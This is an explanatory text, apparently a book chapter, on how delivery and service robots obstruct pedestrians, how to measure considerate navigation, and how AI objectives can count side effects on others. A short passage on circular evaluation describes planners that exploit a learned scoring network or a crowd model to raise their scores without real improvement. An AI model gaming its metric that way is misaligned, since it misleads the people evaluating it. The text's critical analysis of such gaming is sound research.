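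A clear signal can work against the person who sees it. In the earlier example of a robot and a woman who prefer different passing sides, whichever of them visibly commits first gets the side they prefer. The more legible the robot's commitment, the sooner she knows that she has to give way. The legibility score rises with her certainty about the robot's intention, no matter how much the robot's choice delays her. A more considerate planner would take her delay into account when choosing a side, and only then make that choice clear.

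## Keeping out of people's way on pavements and in buildings

A robot can make its intentions clear and still block someone's way. In October 2019, Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh, was crossing a street in her wheelchair when she found a Starship Technologies delivery robot on the kerb ramp at the far side, waiting to cross. She needed the ramp to get out of the road, and the lights changed while she was still in the road. The university paused its trial of the robots after she described the encounter publicly.

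The robot blocked the only step-free route off the road. It hit nobody, and a collision-avoidance system would still rate it as very safe because it was not moving.

Obstruction and collision are different harms, and reducing one can increase the other. Serve Robotics, which runs delivery robots in several American cities, designed its robots to slow down near pedestrians and stop if someone gets too close, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Growing fleet of delivery bots spreads to 40 L.A. neighborhoods* (2026). On a narrow pavement, a stopped robot is still in the way. Robots also stand still when they freeze in a crowd, wait for orders or traffic lights, break down, or get stuck and need help from a remote operator.

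How much a stopped robot obstructs a pavement depends on who is trying to pass. Suppose a pavement narrows to 1.4 metres beside a tree, and a robot 60 centimetres wide stops against the wall. The remaining 80 centimetres is enough for someone on foot, but a wheelchair 70 centimetres wide has only five centimetres to spare on each side. A blind man walking arm in arm with a friend has to let go of her or step into the road.

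### Choosing where to wait

Delivery robots have to wait somewhere between orders. In May 2026, a photographer for The Philadelphia Inquirer found two parked on Chestnut Street, apparently waiting for an order (*Philadelphia lawmakers are skeptical of delivery robots cluttering Center City sidewalks*, 2026).

Kitade, Satake, Kanda and Imai (2013), in *Understanding Suitable Locations for Waiting*, studied where a robot should wait for people while they shop. They found that people choosing a place to wait try not to disturb pedestrians or shops. Their robot estimated the disturbance to pedestrians from laser recordings of where people usually walked, and the disturbance to a shop from how visible the shop was. Users thought it chose more suitable places than a robot that picked at random or one that they steered themselves. These opinions came from the robot's users, not from the people walking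 past.

A planner can compare waiting places by adding the robot's own lost time to the time that passers-by lose:

cost of waiting = m + λTδ

Here m is the time in seconds the robot needs to get to the place and back, λ is the number of people who pass per minute, T is the length of the wait in minutes and δ is each person's average delay in seconds. If six people a minute use a shop door and a robot beside it delays each of them by two seconds, a ten-minute wait there causes 120 seconds of delay. By a blank wall 15 metres away, one person a minute passes and is delayed by a fifth of a second, so the same wait causes two seconds of delay. The trip to the wall and back takes 30 seconds at one metre per second, which brings the total to 32 seconds. The wall is the better place for any wait longer than about two and a half minutes.

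The same calculation gives a bad answer at a kerb ramp. Suppose 200 people an hour use a ramp, one of them in a wheelchair, and a robot stands on it for a minute. About three people lose a second each by walking around it. The wheelchair user has a one-in-60 chance of arriving during that minute, and would then wait 30 seconds on average. The total expected delay is only 3.8 seconds, so if the robot needed ten seconds to move elsewhere, it would stay on the ramp. A fleet that made 100 such stops a day would block a wheelchair user more than once a day on average, sometimes leaving them waiting in the road.

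A hard constraint against stopping on ramps would prevent this, however small the expected delay. Operators may already have the data they need to apply one, since Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, told the Los Angeles Times that the company sometimes shares maps of kerb ramps with cities. A robot would also have to check before crossing that it could get off the ramp on the far side. The constraint cannot help if a robot breaks down on a ramp, and how long the ramp stays blocked then depends on how soon somebody comes to move the robot.

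Several robots together can block a pavement that one robot would leave passable. On 31 August 2026, a group of Coco delivery robots clogged a pavement in Chicago. Coco apologised and blamed a deployment error that made them reroute at the same time as they left their station, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026). A planner that checks one robot's path at a time can miss this kind of blockage. The Robox tour guides at Expo.02 avoided a similar problem by reserving exhibits through a central computer, and a delivery fleet could reserve stretches of pavement in the same way.

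### Giving way at narrow points

Where a robot and a person cannot pass each other, one of them has to wait. The wait is usually shorter if the person goes first, because the robot is slower. Suppose a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second and a woman walking at 1.4 metres per second reach opposite ends of a narrow, six-metre passage at the same moment. She waits 12 seconds if the robot goes first, while the robot waits 4.3 seconds if she does. The robot has to wait to one side of the opening so that she can get out.

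To avoid meeting anyone halfway, the robot should enter only when the passage is empty and nobody will reach the far end in the next 12 seconds. It therefore needs to see almost 17 metres beyond the far end. It also needs a gap of 16.3 seconds between one oncoming person and the next, because the first has to come out before it goes in. If people arrive at random at a rate of λ per second, the average wait for a gap of T seconds is

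(exp(λT) − λT − 1) / λ

| Average time between oncoming people | Robot's average wait |
|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 5 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 25 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 1.8 minutes |
| 3 seconds | 11 minutes |

A robot that always gives way works well in a quiet corridor, but in a busy one it may wait at the opening so long that it gets in the way itself. People usually solve this by eventually letting somebody through. A robot could ask for a turn, take another route or come back at a quieter time.

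Giving way also fails if the other person does not recognise it. Brown and colleagues filmed a cleaning robot that halted in the path of a couple and a mother with her child, who all stopped too. If the robot had kept going, it would probably have been out of their way before they reached it. After a few seconds they started to walk around it, and the robot set off again into the path of the mother and child. The mother had to pull the child along, almost at a run, to get past.

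Pedestrians may be unable to tell whether a robot that has stopped is letting them through. Reinhardt, Prasch and Bengler (2021) argue in *Back-off* that standing still is a poor way for a robot to show that it is yielding. They developed a movement in which the robot backs away from a bottleneck to let a pedestrian go first. This also frees some floor space, but it could surprise anyone behind the robot.

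### Simulating congestion before it forms

A robot can attract a crowd, as RHINO and MINERVA did, and the crowd may take up far more room than the robot. Suppose a shopping-centre corridor is four metres wide, two people a second walk along it, and each metre of free width lets 1.2 people through per second. A robot half a metre wide leaves room for 4.2 people a second, which is more than enough. If the robot and its onlookers take up 2.5 metres, only 1.8 people a second can get past, and the queue grows by 12 people a minute.

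In *Will I Bother Here?*, Kidokoro, Kanda, Brščić and Shiomi (2013) designed a planner for a robot that patrolled a public space. The robot was meant to be seen, so it had reason to favour the busiest spots. The planner combined models of how pedestrians move through the space, how they react to the robot, including by gathering around it, and how comfortable they find walking in the resulting crowd. It simulated what would happen if the robot took each path it was considering, then chose one that would still let people walk comfortably.

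In a field experiment, pedestrians near this robot found walking more comfortable than did those near one that only tried to be seen by as many people as possible. The experiment is better evidence about bystanders than the waiting study because it includes the opinions of people who were trying to walk there.

Unlike most interaction-aware planners, this one forecasts the congestion that people create together, which can trap someone who never comes near the robot. It requires information about how people normally move through the place, and its predictions about onlookers may become outdated. A robot that draws a crowd in its first week may draw nobody after a year, and a planner that still predicted a crowd would avoid places where the robot no longer caused congestion.

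### One hospital robot, two kinds of ward

How much an obstruction matters also depends on what people are trying to do. Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008), in *Robots in Organizations*, studied a hospital where the same autonomous delivery robot served medical wards and post-partum wards, which care for mothers and newborns. The post-partum staff made the robot part of their work and social life, while the medical staff resisted it.

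Nurses in the medical wards had little tolerance for interruptions, and people and many other obstacles in the corridors got in the robot's way and caused breakdowns. Staff also felt that the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits to them. Mutlu and Forlizzi attribute these differences between wards to the patients, whose needs shaped the pace of work, the mood of the ward and the use of its corridors.

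Because all of these things differed together, the study cannot show how much of the resistance was due to blocked corridors. It suggests that using a single setting for the whole hospital would be a mistake. Waiting five seconds behind a robot may not bother a nurse on a calm ward, but may be too much for one hurrying to a patient. An engineer could give staff delays more weight in the medical wards, or schedule deliveries for quieter hours. Neither change would help much if the staff who had to walk around the robot still saw no benefit from it.

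### What people do without being asked

The airport recordings by Brown and colleagues show how much work strangers do to keep a robot moving. In one, a robot headed for a gap between the first and second people in a café queue. The man at the front stepped forward and the two women behind him stepped back. The robot stopped and wiggled from side to side without advancing, so the second person widened the gap. The robot then turned away and went around the other end of the queue, where the third person had to get out of its way.

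Another robot cleaned back and forth about a metre from the doors of a busy toilet, where travellers were waiting beside their luggage. It steered between a couple and their bags, which they had to snatch out of its path, and then stopped in front of the door. A map would have shown that area as open floor. To keep out of the way, the planner would have needed information that people wait outside toilets and that a suitcase on the floor belongs to somebody nearby.

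The timing of a task can matter as much as the path. A robot was cleaning beside an empty airport gate when a plane arrived and its passengers came through. The robot got stuck among them behind a luggage trolley, and a cleaning supervisor had to drive it away. The cleaners preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter. Scheduling robots for quiet hours requires someone who knows the building, but no advance in robotics.

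Brown and colleagues deliberately chose clips that showed problems clearly, so their study cannot be used to estimate how often such problems occur. They point out that the delays were short and that the airport considered the robots a success. Waiting a few seconds outside a toilet is a small inconvenience in return for a clean floor. But nobody asked the passengers whether they would accept it, and the cleaners who supervised the robots had extra work that a count of cleaned floors would not include.

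### Chicago, Glendale and Toronto

On a public pavement, no single manager can schedule the robots to run at night. Chicago's City Council approved a pilot of delivery robots in 2022. CBS News' *Chicago Ald. Daniel La Spata seeks feedback about rolling delivery robots* reports that Coco received a licence in November 2024, Serve began in September 2025, and the pilot will end in May 2027 unless the council extends it. From the beginning, the city wanted to know whether robots could replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users".

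Josh Robertson, who lives in Chicago's Lincoln Park neighbourhood, first thought the city's food delivery robots looked futuristic. Then one came towards his family on the pavement with its headlights on, and "we instinctively got out of its way". He started a petition to pause the pilot until the city released data on safety and accessibility, held a hearing on jobs and set clear rules. The petition had more than 800 signatures in the autumn of 2025 and about 3,700 by March 2026, when WBEZ published *Inside the debate behind Chicago's food delivery robots*. By October 2026 it had more than 4,600, according to CBS News' *Chicago lawsuits accuse robot delivery companies Coco and Serve*.

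In early 2026, Daniel La Spata, the alderman for the 1st Ward, asked residents whether the two companies should be allowed to expand there. Almost 500 people replied, according to Block Club Chicago's *Why Many Chicagoans Are Saying No To More Delivery Robots*. La Spata (2026) reported in *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* that 83.7% strongly disagreed. He refused the expansion but let Coco keep operating in the part of the ward it already served.

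The survey is good evidence that some residents strongly oppose the robots, but it cannot show how many do, because the respondents chose to take part and 500 people are only about 1% of a Chicago ward. Alderman Bill Conway, whose 34th Ward was where the robots started out, told Axios that his office had received only a handful of questions (*Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots*, 2025). That is also weak evidence, because someone who steps aside for a robot and walks on may never contact an alderman.

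The robots still spread elsewhere after the refusal. In December 2026, Serve expanded to three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents, according to CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* (2026). Streetsblog Chicago's *Today's Headlines for Wednesday, December 2* (2026) lists a report of plans for robots in more wards on the South and West Sides.

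Delivery robots were operating in Glendale, California, before the council had rules for them. On 31 March 2026, the council voted 3–2 to bring back a moratorium, according to Butcher's *Delivery Robots Halted in the City*. The Los Angeles Times described the moratorium as already in force, but the robots were still running in May. On 14 July, the council chose a citywide pilot instead, again by 3–2, according to Butcher's *Council Votes to Implement PDD Pilot Program*. In September, it approved a one-year pilot for two operators with 30 robots each, once they had signed agreements the city could cancel with 30 days' notice. Butcher's *Privacy Issues and Flock Cameras* reports that council member Elen Asatryan pushed for operators to respond faster to breakdowns.

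Two members of the Glendale council disagreed about the robots partly because they were talking about different harms. Ara Najarian, who was mayor in March, said that the robots stopped for pedestrians and were "not knocking down disabled people". His successor, Ardy Kassakhian, described a "stand-off" between a robot and an elderly person in an article republished by the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline, and said that broken-down robots had been in the way. A robot that always stops for pedestrians could still block their path.

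Toronto has banned the robots from its pavements since 2021. The city's accessibility advisory committee had supported a ban because of the hazard to people with limited mobility or sight. The ban removes the risk of obstruction but also excludes robots that might have kept out of people's way.

### What the incident figures count

Coco and Serve reported only a handful of safety incidents in Chicago in 2025, when their robots covered nearly 30,000 miles of pavement. Five incidents would be about one every 6,000 miles. *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*, a Chicago Tribune article republished by GovTech, gives these figures. It appeared after a Coco robot and a Serve robot each smashed a glass bus shelter in the same week of March 2026. Coco said it had not hit such a structure before in more than a million miles of deliveries. Serve said it was reviewing what had happened.

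The other incidents in the article include a man who said he needed stitches after tripping over a Serve robot on his way to catch a bus. Serve said he had walked away with no visible marks, although it later processed a claim for him. A Coco robot ended up in a canal, and three Serve robots were found flipped over. None of these incidents involved someone being unable to get past a robot. If the robots had made one person step aside per kilometre, about 48,000 people would have had to do so in the year, and the number of safety incidents could have stayed the same.

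Serve has also said that more than 99% of its deliveries go smoothly, according to CBS News' *Glendale sees robot delivery fleet boom*. At that rate, up to 170 of the 17,000 deliveries made in Glendale by then did not go smoothly. Like other counts of completed deliveries, the percentage may leave out the people who had to step aside.

Fleet size will matter more as the companies grow. The journalist Ainsley Harris told Connecticut Public (2026) that Serve had built 2,000 robots and that Coco was talking about 10,000. People who find a robot a curiosity when they meet one a week will find them a nuisance when they meet ten on the way to work each day, even if every robot gives way equally well. A planner that considers only the current encounter can't account for how often a pedestrian has already stepped aside for other robots.

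### Who agreed, and whose access comes first

Better planning can reduce the trouble a trip causes, but it doesn't settle whether the robot should be on the pavement at all. Kassakhian complained that "no one asked us for permission". Futurism reported that Yariel Diaz, Serve's director of government affairs, defended the service as an option for customers and said, "It is not a mandate". That is true for customers, but a man pushing a pram past the restaurant cannot opt out of sharing the pavement with the robot.

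The companies' strongest argument is that the meals would be delivered anyway. Alex Nelson, who manages Serve's Chicago fleet, asked WBEZ whether opponents would accept a burrito arriving by car instead. Najarian made a similar point about drivers who double-park and run across traffic. Serve counts its 20,000 Glendale deliveries as 20,000 fewer car trips, but some customers might otherwise have walked, used a cycle courier or cooked. Even if the number is right, the robots reduce traffic for drivers by making the pavement more crowded for pedestrians, some of whom cannot drive.

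Consulting the public about pavement robots is difficult. Before its South Side expansion, Serve Robotics held an event where residents could see the robots and ask questions, as it describes in *“Free Lunch on the Robots” Comes to Chicago’s 6th Ward*. The event informed residents but did not let them refuse the robots. A council vote does allow refusal, but a majority could approve robots that hardly affect them and regularly block a few wheelchair users. If one respondent in 200 uses a wheelchair, their objections would barely affect the overall result of even a perfectly representative survey.

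For this reason, access for disabled pedestrians works better as a condition of the permit than as one more preference to weigh. The city can require a minimum clear width, ban stopping on ramps and set a time limit for removing broken robots, and engineers can turn the first two into hard constraints. Disabled people may also benefit from delivery, since a robot can bring a meal to someone who finds it hard to go out. When the two needs conflict, the pedestrian has the stronger claim, because the meal can arrive late or come another way, while someone stuck in the road may have only one ramp back to the pavement.

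## Measuring whether a robot was considerate

Checking whether a moving robot treated people considerately is harder than measuring whether a parked one leaves enough room to pass. Francis and colleagues cite surveys that found close to a hundred measures of social navigation in use. Some describe the robot's trip, others its encounter with a person, and others the encounter's effect on that person.

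### One encounter scored three ways

The usual measures of the robot's trip are whether it reached its goal, how long it took and how far it drove. Success weighted by path length, or SPL, combines two of these:

SPL = S × L / max(P, L)

Here S is 1 if the robot reached its goal and 0 if it did not, L is the length of the shortest possible path, and P is the length of the path the robot took. A robot that reaches its goal in ten metres when the shortest path is eight scores 0.8.

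Measures of the encounter include the closest distance between the robot and the person, and how long the robot was inside the person's personal space. Another is the shortest time to collision, assuming both keep going in a straight line.

Measures of the person's experience include delay, detour, changes of speed and questionnaire answers. Delay is the time the person took minus the time they would have taken without the robot, and detour is the same calculation for distance walked.

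Suppose a robot and a woman are crossing a hall at right angles. The robot has eight metres to go at one metre per second, and she has 14 metres to go at 1.4 metres per second. If neither reacts, they will reach the crossing point together after four seconds. In one version, the robot keeps going, and she stops 1.4 metres short of the crossing point for two seconds. In the other, the robot stops one metre short of it for two seconds while she walks past. In the table, both are assumed to stop and start instantly, and distances are between their centres.

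| Describes | Measure | Robot keeps going | Robot waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot | Reached its goal | Yes | Yes |
| The robot | Time | 8 s | 10 s |
| The robot | SPL | 1 | 1 |
| The encounter | Closest distance | 1.4 m | 1.0 m |
| The encounter | Shortest time to collision | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| The encounter | Time within 1.2 m of each other | 0 s | 0.9 s |
| The woman | Delay | 2 s | 0 s |
| The woman | Detour | 0 m | 0 m |
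| The woman | Largest drop in speed | 1.4 m/s | 0 m/s |

The robot that keeps going arrives sooner and never comes within 1.2 metres of her. Only her delay and drop in speed show that it was inconsiderate. The encounter measures do not detect this, because the distance between the two is the same whichever one gives way. The robot that keeps going even scores better on them, because she stops further from the crossing point than the other robot does.

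Competitions have scored robots this way. The 2021 iGibson Challenge, held in simulated homes, rewarded robots for reaching the goal quickly and staying out of people's personal space. If personal space extends half a metre, neither robot in the example enters it, so the faster one wins.

Of the 19 computed measures that Francis and colleagues recommend, only "aggregated time", the time a chosen group needs to reach its goals, takes account of how long other people's trips last. If a researcher adds the robot's time to the woman's, the total is 20 seconds in both versions, because the robot saves the two seconds she loses. If the researcher counts only her time, the measure is 12 seconds when the robot keeps going and 10 when it waits.

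Nobody can observe how long a pedestrian would have taken without the robot, so researchers have to estimate her delay using her usual walking speed or trials with no robot. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* (Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues, 2025) objects that a measure of how much a robot disturbs pedestrians' movement depends on how many people are present and ignores the robot's task. A two-second delay is easier to excuse if the robot is carrying an emergency drug. Measuring delay also doesn't show whether the robot startled someone who kept walking.

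### Questionnaires

Researchers can ask people whether a robot startled them. Francis and colleagues recommend answer options that fit the question. For example, "How safe was the robot's motion?" could have options from "unsafe" to "safe", plus "not applicable". They also advise keeping questionnaires short, because answers become less reliable as the number of questions grows.

If several questions are meant to capture the same quality, Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer them:

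α = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the questions' variances / variance of the total score)

where k is the number of questions. Suppose there are four questions about politeness, and the answers to each have a variance of 1. If the answers are unrelated, the total score has a variance of 4 and α is 0. If people who answer one question favourably tend to answer the others favourably too, the total might have a variance of 10, which gives an α of 0.8. A high value shows that the questions go together, but not that they measure politeness. People who like gadgets might give the robot high marks on everything.

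A group at Google used this check to improve a questionnaire over three successive papers, dropping or changing unreliable questions. Such work was rare. Francis and colleagues compared nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tests for comparing robots, and only Google's based its evaluation fully on people's responses. It was also the only one whose designers were validating their questionnaire, and they had not finished.

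### Replayed and simulated crowds

One of the easiest tests to run puts a simulated robot into a recording of real pedestrians. The recorded people follow their original paths whatever the robot does, so their delay and detour are always zero. If the woman in the example came from a recording, she would not stop, and the robot that kept going would drive into her. The test would count a collision where a real encounter would have delayed her by two seconds. It would also count a collision against a robot that needed her to move over by only ten centimetres.

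The recordings are limited. Mavrogiannis and colleagues examined the five scenes in ETH and UCY, the two most widely used collections. None of the scenes has more than 0.75 people per square metre, which is less crowded than the university cafeteria at its busiest. People's paths were 91% to 98% efficient on average, so the path of a robot that drove straight to its goal would probably resemble them closely. Most such collections do not record where people were going, so a tester giving the robot a pedestrian's task has to treat the end of the recorded path as the destination.

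Simulated pedestrians can react to the robot, but the results depend on the rule the pedestrians follow. Mavrogiannis and colleagues showed this by having a robot cross a circle among 5 to 49 simulated people, with 100 random starting arrangements for each crowd size. One version of the robot drove straight towards its goal and stopped only if somebody was within 20 centimetres, and another had no sensors.

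ORCA is a collision-avoidance method in which each party makes half of the adjustment needed to avoid a collision. When the simulated people followed it, the robot without sensors and the robot that stopped at 20 centimetres both reached their goals sooner than a robot that also followed ORCA, because the crowd went around them. The robot that stopped at 20 centimetres also did about as well as the best planners trained by reinforcement learning. In a crowd that followed the social-force model, that robot failed to reach its goal once the crowd became dense, and the robot without sensors collided in more than 70% of cases.

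When simulated people readily make way, scoring a robot on time to goal therefore rewards it for leaving them to do the avoiding. Measuring how far they had to move would probably have shown that the robot without sensors wasn't avoiding anyone, even in the ORCA crowd. Mavrogiannis and colleagues suggest varying how attentive simulated people are and how willing they are to change course. HuNavSim, one of the nine benchmarks, includes people who react to the robot with surprise, curiosity, fear or aggression. A designer can use it to test whether a robot copes with a fearful pedestrian, but the pedestrian shows fear only in the ways the programmer imagined.

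### Staged encounters and field trials

In a laboratory, researchers can have real people repeat the same encounter with different planners. To make experiments comparable, Francis and colleagues propose a "scenario card" that specifies the space, the robot's task, what people should do, and what counts as success or failure. In their example, a robot and a person approach head-on in a space wide enough to pass. The robot fails if it hits the person or does not get through in time. Ideally, it goes around the person "in a socially acceptable manner".

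The card standardises the set-up, but the researcher still has to make that judgement. Francis and colleagues also warn against defining a scenario so narrowly that it excludes things people naturally do. For example, a recording of a head-on approach should still count as one if the pedestrian stops to answer her phone.

Staged tests cannot show how often an encounter happens in ordinary life, and they seldom include unplanned events. Participants also know they are there because of the robot. Mavrogiannis and colleagues criticise many laboratory studies for using encounters that are too simple or too specific.

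Field trials include people who are late, distracted or carrying shopping. But no two encounters are alike, so it is hard to know whether a better result came from the planner or from a quieter afternoon. Field trials can also miss people who avoid the robot altogether. Someone who sees it at the far end of a corridor and takes the stairs instead may make a longer detour than anyone who walks past it, but a measure that covers only people near the robot will leave her out.

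Francis and colleagues therefore want researchers to use the methods in sequence. Field trials reveal common or dangerous problems, which researchers can recreate in the laboratory and then turn into standard tests.

### Guidelines and disagreements among experts

The same paper gives eight guidelines for using measures:

1. Report standard navigation measures such as success and collisions, because a considerate robot still has to work.
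2. Use computed measures in simulation to weed out bad planners before people meet them.
3. Choose thresholds that suit the setting, and report them.
4. Where measures learned from people's ratings exist, use them to improve the robot during development.
5. Judge social behaviour with validated questionnaires once the robot is reliable.
6. Keep experiments consistent to avoid bias.
7. Analyse the results repeatedly, improving the measures and questionnaires along the way.
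8. Report several kinds of measure, and show how the results are distributed.

In the crossing example, the robot that waits intrudes on the woman for 0.9 seconds if the threshold is 1.2 metres, but not at all if it is 0.5 metres, so a reader who doesn't know the threshold can't interpret the score. The last guideline matters for fairness, because an average delay of two seconds could mean that everybody lost two seconds, or that one person in 30 lost a minute.

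Francis and colleagues ask that benchmarks include measures of social behaviour, numerical results, existing planners to compare against, tests that others can repeat with few resources, evaluations grounded in data from people, and validated questionnaires. The nine benchmarks show how hard it is to meet all of these criteria at once. Most of the benchmarks that anyone could download and run did not use people's judgements. Google's did, but it had to be set up by hand for each experiment.

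The experts at the 2022 symposium disagreed on how to judge success. Many regarded people's ratings as the gold standard. Others replied that good surveys are expensive, difficult, and unsuitable for testing a planner that might be unsafe. Some also thought that questions such as how a robot responds to moving obstacles were worth studying without ratings. The paper does not report how many people held each view, so readers can't tell from it what most experts think.

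Mavrogiannis and colleagues are more critical of the field's record, saying that simulation studies dominate it and that many tests with real people are demonstrations too small to support statistical conclusions. They call for a shared benchmark that specifies the task, the robot, the number and role of the people, the setting, the measures and the planners to compare. Even such a benchmark would cover only a small sample of real encounters, so they also suggest formal verification, which means mathematically proving that the software meets a safety condition.

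### Agreement between computed measures and ratings

If a computed measure closely matched people's ratings, researchers could use it when a survey was too expensive. In *Metrics vs Surveys*, Trepella, Martini and colleagues (2025) compared eleven such measures with people's ratings of 24 runs by a real robot. The robot went through eight situations, such as overtaking somebody in a corridor, three times each with different planner settings. Seventy people from Italy, Spain and France watched overhead animations of the runs and rated how unobtrusive, friendly and smooth the robot was, and how early it adjusted its path to avoid people.

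Measures of distance matched the ratings best and were related to unobtrusiveness, friendliness and early avoidance. The team had expected smoothness to depend on how much the robot turned, but the only measure related to it strongly enough was the time the robot took to reach its goal.

None of the eleven metrics measured the person's delay or detour. The closest was "social work", which sums the forces that the social-force model predicts for the robot and nearby pedestrians. It did not correlate strongly with any of the ratings.

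The team also sorted the runs into two groups according to people's ratings, then again according to the computed measures, and scored how well the groupings matched. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is what chance would give on average. With all eleven measures, the score was −0.04. The best combination, which used speed, social work per second and three measures of closeness, scored 0.54. However, the team found it by trying all 2,047 combinations on only 24 runs, so some of the match is probably luck.

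Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues instead trained a neural network, SN26, to predict people's ratings. They collected 4,427 robot trips, all but 182 of them simulated, and created more trips by removing walls from some scenes. Raters watched each trip from above, read a description of the robot's task and gave a score from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". The table shows how well several measures correlated with the scores on trips not used to train the network. Linear correlation tests for a straight-line relationship, and rank correlation only for a consistent order.

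| Measure | Linear correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Closest distance to a person | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Collisions with people | −0.39 | −0.37 |
| Share of the trip within 0.4 m of a person | −0.32 | −0.42 |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Path efficiency | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| SN26 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The closest distance has almost no linear correlation with the scores but a moderate rank correlation, possibly because distance matters when the robot is very near and hardly matters beyond that, as in the hallway experiments on comfort.

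SN26 did much better than any single measure, but it combines most of them, so a simple weighted sum of the same measures would have been a fairer comparison. SN26's accuracy also depends little on the robot's task. A language model turned each task description into numbers for urgency, risk and so on, and removing the urgency numbers raised the average error only from 0.160 to 0.162, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the information about collisions raised it to 0.190.

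The network's inputs include the robot's speed, its distance from people and any collisions, but not whether a person slowed down, stopped or took a longer path. A rater watching the video could see the woman in the crossing example stop, but the network would have to infer from indirect signs that she had given way.

The choice of raters also affects what the network learned. Of 49 people, the team removed 15 who did not answer all the control questions and another 12 who either gave inconsistent answers when a question was repeated or disagreed too much with the average, which left 22. Removing careless raters makes sense, but someone who walks with a frame might consistently disagree with the majority for good reason, and the network can't learn that person's view if the team has removed their answers.

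### Scoring a planner on its own cost

An evaluation is circular when researchers score a planner on the same quantity it was designed to minimise. Suppose a planner minimises the time its robot spends within 1.2 metres of people, and correctly predicts that the woman at the crossing will stop. The robot will keep going, because this gives an intrusion time of zero, compared with 0.9 seconds if it waits. If researchers then score it on intrusion time, it beats the robot that waited. The score confirms that the planner minimised intrusion time well, but doesn't measure how long the woman was delayed.

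Trepella and colleagues' study has a milder form of this problem. In some runs, the robot's planner penalised closeness to people or social work, both of which the team also tested as measures. The robot therefore kept more distance in some runs than in others, which may have strengthened the relationship between distance and ratings. The animations may have strengthened it too, because viewers looking from above can judge distance more easily than the noise or bulk of an approaching robot.

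Crowd models cause another kind of circularity. Mavrogiannis and colleagues report that most recent studies use ORCA pedestrians both to train a planner and to test it, so the planner may do well in the test by exploiting how ORCA pedestrians move. In the researchers' own simulations, learned planners did poorly in crowds unlike those they had trained on, although training in the more varied social-force crowd improved their performance in the ORCA crowd.

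A learned measure still has this problem. Bachiller-Burgos and colleagues suggest using measures like SN26 to train planners as well as to compare them. A planner trained to get a high score would tend to find the cases where the network scores a trip higher than people would. Its score could keep rising after people had stopped noticing any improvement. To check for this, researchers would need new ratings from people, or a measure the planner was not trained on, such as delay.

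### Novelty, familiarity and volunteers

People's reactions change as they get used to a robot. When they first meet it, they may crowd around it or test it, as RHINO's visitors did. Later they learn how it moves, so it may score better on a participant's fifth trial than on the first even if its software stays the same. In one study that Francis and colleagues cite, a robot that showed people its signals in advance had fewer conflicts with them in a hallway.

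Developers are especially likely to misjudge their own robots. Some symposium participants described robots that had a good record around the development team but collided with visitors, probably because the team had learned, without realising it, to keep far enough away. Participants also reported that the staff who looked after the robots every day were the most forgiving of errors, followed by robot researchers and then people new to robots. University studies often recruit students, some of whom already know robots from their courses or from seeing them around campus.

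Volunteers also differ from bystanders because they have set time aside for the robot. A two-second delay may matter little to someone paid for an hour but a lot to someone running for a train. Field trials reach real bystanders, but researchers need their consent to question them, and those in the greatest hurry are the least likely to stop. Suppose a robot annoys 20 of the 100 people who pass it. If 10% of the annoyed people and 40% of the others answer a questionnaire, only two of the 34 replies (6%) will be complaints, even though the robot annoyed 20% of the people who passed it.

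Researchers can measure people's delays and detours without surveying them, so the results can include people who hurried past. Using cameras to do this raises a separate question of consent, and Francis and colleagues ask researchers to respect people's privacy as well as their time.

### Where the safety standard stops

ISO 13482 is the international safety standard for robots that work around people outside factories. The published edition dates from 2014, and DIN's *Robotics* lists it under a title that refers to "personal care robots". The standard requires manufacturers to design out hazards where they can, protect people from the rest, and give users the information they need to operate the robot safely.

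A new edition will extend the title to service robots in general. ISO registered its final draft in July 2025, and it was still awaiting approval in June 2026. According to its summary, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* covers personal and commercial robots but not industrial or medical ones. It deals with hazards, physical contact between people and robots, and functional safety, meaning that protective functions such as an emergency stop must work reliably. An earlier draft, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), contained no requirements for robots in road traffic, so it may not have covered a delivery robot crossing a street.

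The summary does not mention comfort, delay or courtesy. A robot that frightened somebody into falling might count as a hazard, but one that made people wait probably would not. In the crossing example, neither robot touches the woman, so a test based on contact would pass both. To distinguish them, a standard would need a limit on something like her two-second delay, and somebody would have to decide how long a wait is reasonable.

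## Other people's goals in an AI agent's objective

A robot can inconvenience people after it has gone. If it pushes a shared trolley into a doorway while nobody is around, measures such as its closest distance to a person won't reflect the problem, but the next person who needs the door will find the trolley in the way. AI safety researchers call this a side effect, a change that an agent causes but its task doesn't require. Their standard example is a robot that breaks a vase because the vase is on the shortest path and the robot's objective doesn't cover vases.

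One remedy is an impact regularizer, which penalizes large changes to the surroundings. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) call the first results promising for some kinds of side effect, but say important challenges remain. The size of a change doesn't show whether anybody minds it, since moving a trolley out of a doorway changes the room as much as putting it there.

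In *Be Considerate*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2022) count a side effect as negative if it reduces other people's future wellbeing or their ability to act. Their objective contains no distances or zones, so it can apply to agents that don't move through physical space.

### A reward for what others can do afterwards

The agent learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward r₁ for each step of its task. Alamdari and colleagues add a second term when the task ends:

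r = α₁r₁ for every step before the last

r = α₁r₁ + γα₂F(s′) for the last step

Here s′ is the state the agent leaves its surroundings in, F measures how well others can do from there, and γ discounts later rewards. The designer sets the weights α₁ and α₂, which the paper calls "caring coefficients". If α₂ is zero, the agent ignores everyone else.

F is built from value functions. A value function V gives the total reward that somebody can expect from a given state onwards. The agent doesn't know what others want, so it works with a list of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. The list may describe several people or several guesses about one person. The paper gives three versions of F:

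- Average: F = Σ P(V) V(s′)
- Worst case: F = the lowest V(s′) among all the value functions with a probability above zero
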